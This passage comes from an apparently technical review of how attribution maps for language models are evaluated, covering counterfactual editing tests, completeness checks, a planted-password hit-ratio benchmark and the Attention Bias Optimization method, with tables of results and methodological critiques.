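| Rewrite with a language model | 1.4% to 8.3% |

A version of Gemma fine-tuned to classify the reviews almost never crossed its threshold, whatever the change, but this doesn't mean the altered sentences were natural. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh explain that fine-tuning for one task makes a model less sensitive to a text's general style.

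Their proposed test uses the rewriting model, which they call an editor. They train it by hiding 5% to 50% of the words in a labelled text and having it restore them, given the label. The test then works like this:

1. Make a contrastive map that explains why the classifier chose its label over the runner-up.
2. Hide the 10% of tokens with the highest scores.
3. Give the editor the runner-up label and have it fill the gaps.
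4. If the classifier still gives its original label, hide another 10% and try again, up to 50%.

For example, the editor might change "The film is a delight" to "The film is a bore". A better map should let it change the label with fewer edits. The table gives the average percentage of hidden tokens with the smallest of the three editors, where lower is better and a failure counts as 50%:

| Method | Fine-tuned, sentences | Fine-tuned, long reviews | Instruction-tuned, sentences | Instruction-tuned, long reviews |
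|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 33.4 | 31.0 | 41.5 | 42.3 |
| Leave-one-out | 35.5 | 32.7 | 40.8 | 43.1 |
| Input times gradient | 40.5 | 36.1 | 42.9 | 41.2 |
| Kernel SHAP | 44.1 | 44.0 | 43.6 | 43.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 45.7 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 43.4 |
| Random scores | 44.6 | 43.8 | 44.8 | 45.4 |

The simplest methods do best on the fine-tuned model, while Integrated Gradients and Kernel SHAP do no better than chance. All the methods are much closer to chance on the instruction-tuned model, and none consistently beats chance on a third dataset, which consists of news articles.

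Integrated Gradients may be better than this result suggests. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh use only five steps, far fewer than usual. They also rescale the maps for the two labels separately before subtracting one from the other. Subtracting the original maps would explain the difference between the labels exactly, but rescaling them first removes that property. They treat Kernel SHAP the same way.

The choice of edit also affects which attribution method scores best. On the fine-tuned model, deletion, masking and fluent edits rank the methods similarly. On the instruction-tuned model, the three editors that produce fluent edits still agree with one another, but the rankings from deletion and masking agree poorly with theirs and with each other. This is good evidence against using deletion to rank methods on general-purpose models. The editors' agreement is weaker evidence that their own rankings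 are right, because all three learned the same task from the same data.

Fluent edits also change what the test measures. An editor that can write anything in a gap could replace a neutral word so that "a film" becomes "a terrible film", and the classifier would probably change its label. The edit would show that the new word can change the answer, but not that the old word caused the original one. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh acknowledge that an editor might exploit shortcuts in the classifier. Averaging over all possible replacements, as Shilpika and colleagues do when making their maps, would avoid choosing a replacement that forces a particular answer.

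The experiments cover only classification, where the editor's target is the runner-up label. A generated biography has no opposite answer to use as a target, so the test would need a foil (an alternative token) for each token and an editor trained to produce it.

### Scores that add up but rank badly

Checking completeness requires little more than adding up the scores, but it tests their total, while the deletion curve depends on their ranking. Doubling every score in a complete map raises the completeness error to 100% without changing the deletion curve. A complete map still passes the check if its scores are shuffled among the tokens, even though the ranking is then worthless.

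Nguyen's results on the mixture-of-experts model suggest that the two properties are also only weakly related in practice, since maps with larger completeness errors did only slightly worse in deletion and insertion tests. Noise may have weakened the correlation, because each test altered 12 positions and compared the map with only five random orderings, which makes the measured advantage for any one token imprecise. The results also come from one method on one model, so they show that completeness can't replace a test of the ranking, but not how strongly the two are related in general.

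### A password in a haystack

Researchers can test a map without damaging the text by planting the answer themselves. In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) hide a sentence such as "The password to get into the zone of Hagazin is 'Yin'" in a long passage of irrelevant text. The place is invented, so the model can't know the password from its training. The prompt ends by asking for the password, and the researchers check that the model answers correctly before making a map for "Yin".

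Their measure is the hit ratio:

hit ratio = scores on the system prompt, the password sentence and the question / total scores

They tested seven methods on Llama-2-7B and varied the position of the password. The table shows six of the methods, their own method, ABO, and a map that scores every token equally. The last two columns show each hit ratio divided by that of the equal-score map.

| Method | Hit ratio, 1,000 tokens | Hit ratio, 4,000 tokens | Times chance, 1,000 | Times chance, 4,000 |
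|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | 7.5% | 1.9% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gradient norm | 11.5% | 2.3% | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Input times gradient | 12.2% | 1.7% | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| TDD | 15.6% | 3.4% | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| TokenSHAP | 17.7% | 5.2% | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| AtMan | 19.9% | 4.3% | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| AT2 | 21.2% | 6.6% | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| ABO | 41.8% | 18.8% | 5.6 | 10.0 |

(TDD scores tokens by how the predicted distribution develops along the prompt.) The hit ratio falls as the filler grows, but so does the chance level, because the same 75 or so relevant tokens become a smaller part of the prompt. Relative to chance, AT2 and TokenSHAP improve with length, although Zhang and colleagues describe the fall in the hit ratio as a collapse in accuracy. The two gradient methods do get worse relative to chance, and at 4,000 tokens they are close to useless on this measure.

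The hit ratio can also make a perfect ranking look bad. Suppose each of the 75 relevant tokens scores 1 and each filler token scores 0.1. Every relevant token ranks above every filler token, yet the hit ratio falls from 45% at 1,000 tokens to 16% at 4,000. But a map that put all its importance on the question and none on the password would get 100%. Reporting how highly the map ranks the word "Yin" in the password sentence would be more informative.

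The test also assumes that the filler has no effect on the answer, which Zhang and colleagues don't check. Filler takes up attention and changes the position of the password, so replacing or removing it could easily change the probability of "Yin". Their experiment with three contradictory passwords suggests that position matters, since the model consistently preferred the first one. A gradient map could also be correct to give a filler word some importance, because a small change to that word's embedding might affect the prediction. The filler would be a better control if researchers first varied it and showed that the answer's probability stayed the same.

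The maps often highlighted common words such as "the" and the breaks between sentences. Some of this is probably error, but the test alone can't separate error from real influence unrelated to the password's meaning.

### Attention Bias Optimization

The contradictory passwords led Zhang and colleagues to their remedy. When they raised the raw attention scores for the second password, its probability rose from about 14% to 40%, and the model's answer changed to match. Attention Bias Optimization, or ABO, turns this into an attribution method. It adds a number α_i to the raw attention scores for each token, in all heads and layers, and adjusts these numbers to minimise

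−log p(target) + λ × Σ_i σ(α_i)

The first term rewards biases that make the target more likely. In the second term, σ converts each bias to a value between 0 and 1, and λ sets the strength of the penalty on large values. The learned biases are the attribution scores.

ABO's hit ratios are far above those of the other methods, but its second term pushes down the scores of tokens that don't help, which raises the hit ratio, and the other methods have no such term. Raising their scores to a power, as Huang and Chan do, would also concentrate the scores on fewer tokens and make the comparison fairer.

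The formula also doesn't fix the overall level of the biases. Softmax depends only on the differences between raw scores, so lowering every bias by the same amount can make the penalty as small as you like without changing the model's prediction or making the biases more selective. The scores must therefore depend on where the optimisation starts and when it stops, unless the software fixes the level in a way the formula omits. Zhang and colleagues do report that the results vary between runs.

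ABO also measures something slightly different from what the needle test checks. It finds tokens that would make the target more likely if the model attended to them more. A second copy of the password could therefore get a high score even if the model didn't use it to produce the answer.

A test on ordinary questions gives better evidence that the scores are useful. Zhang and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring tokens from long question-answering prompts and measured Qwen3-14B's accuracy on the remaining text. With half of the tokens removed, accuracy was 81.7% with ABO, 81.2% with AT2 and 79.6% with gradient norms. With 95% removed, it was 51.2%, 36.2% and 10.1%, respectively. ABO is much better at finding a very small set of tokens that still supports an answer, but it has little advantage when only half are removed. Keeping 5% of the tokens leaves only fragments of text, so part of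 ABO's lead may come from choosing fragments that the model can still understand.
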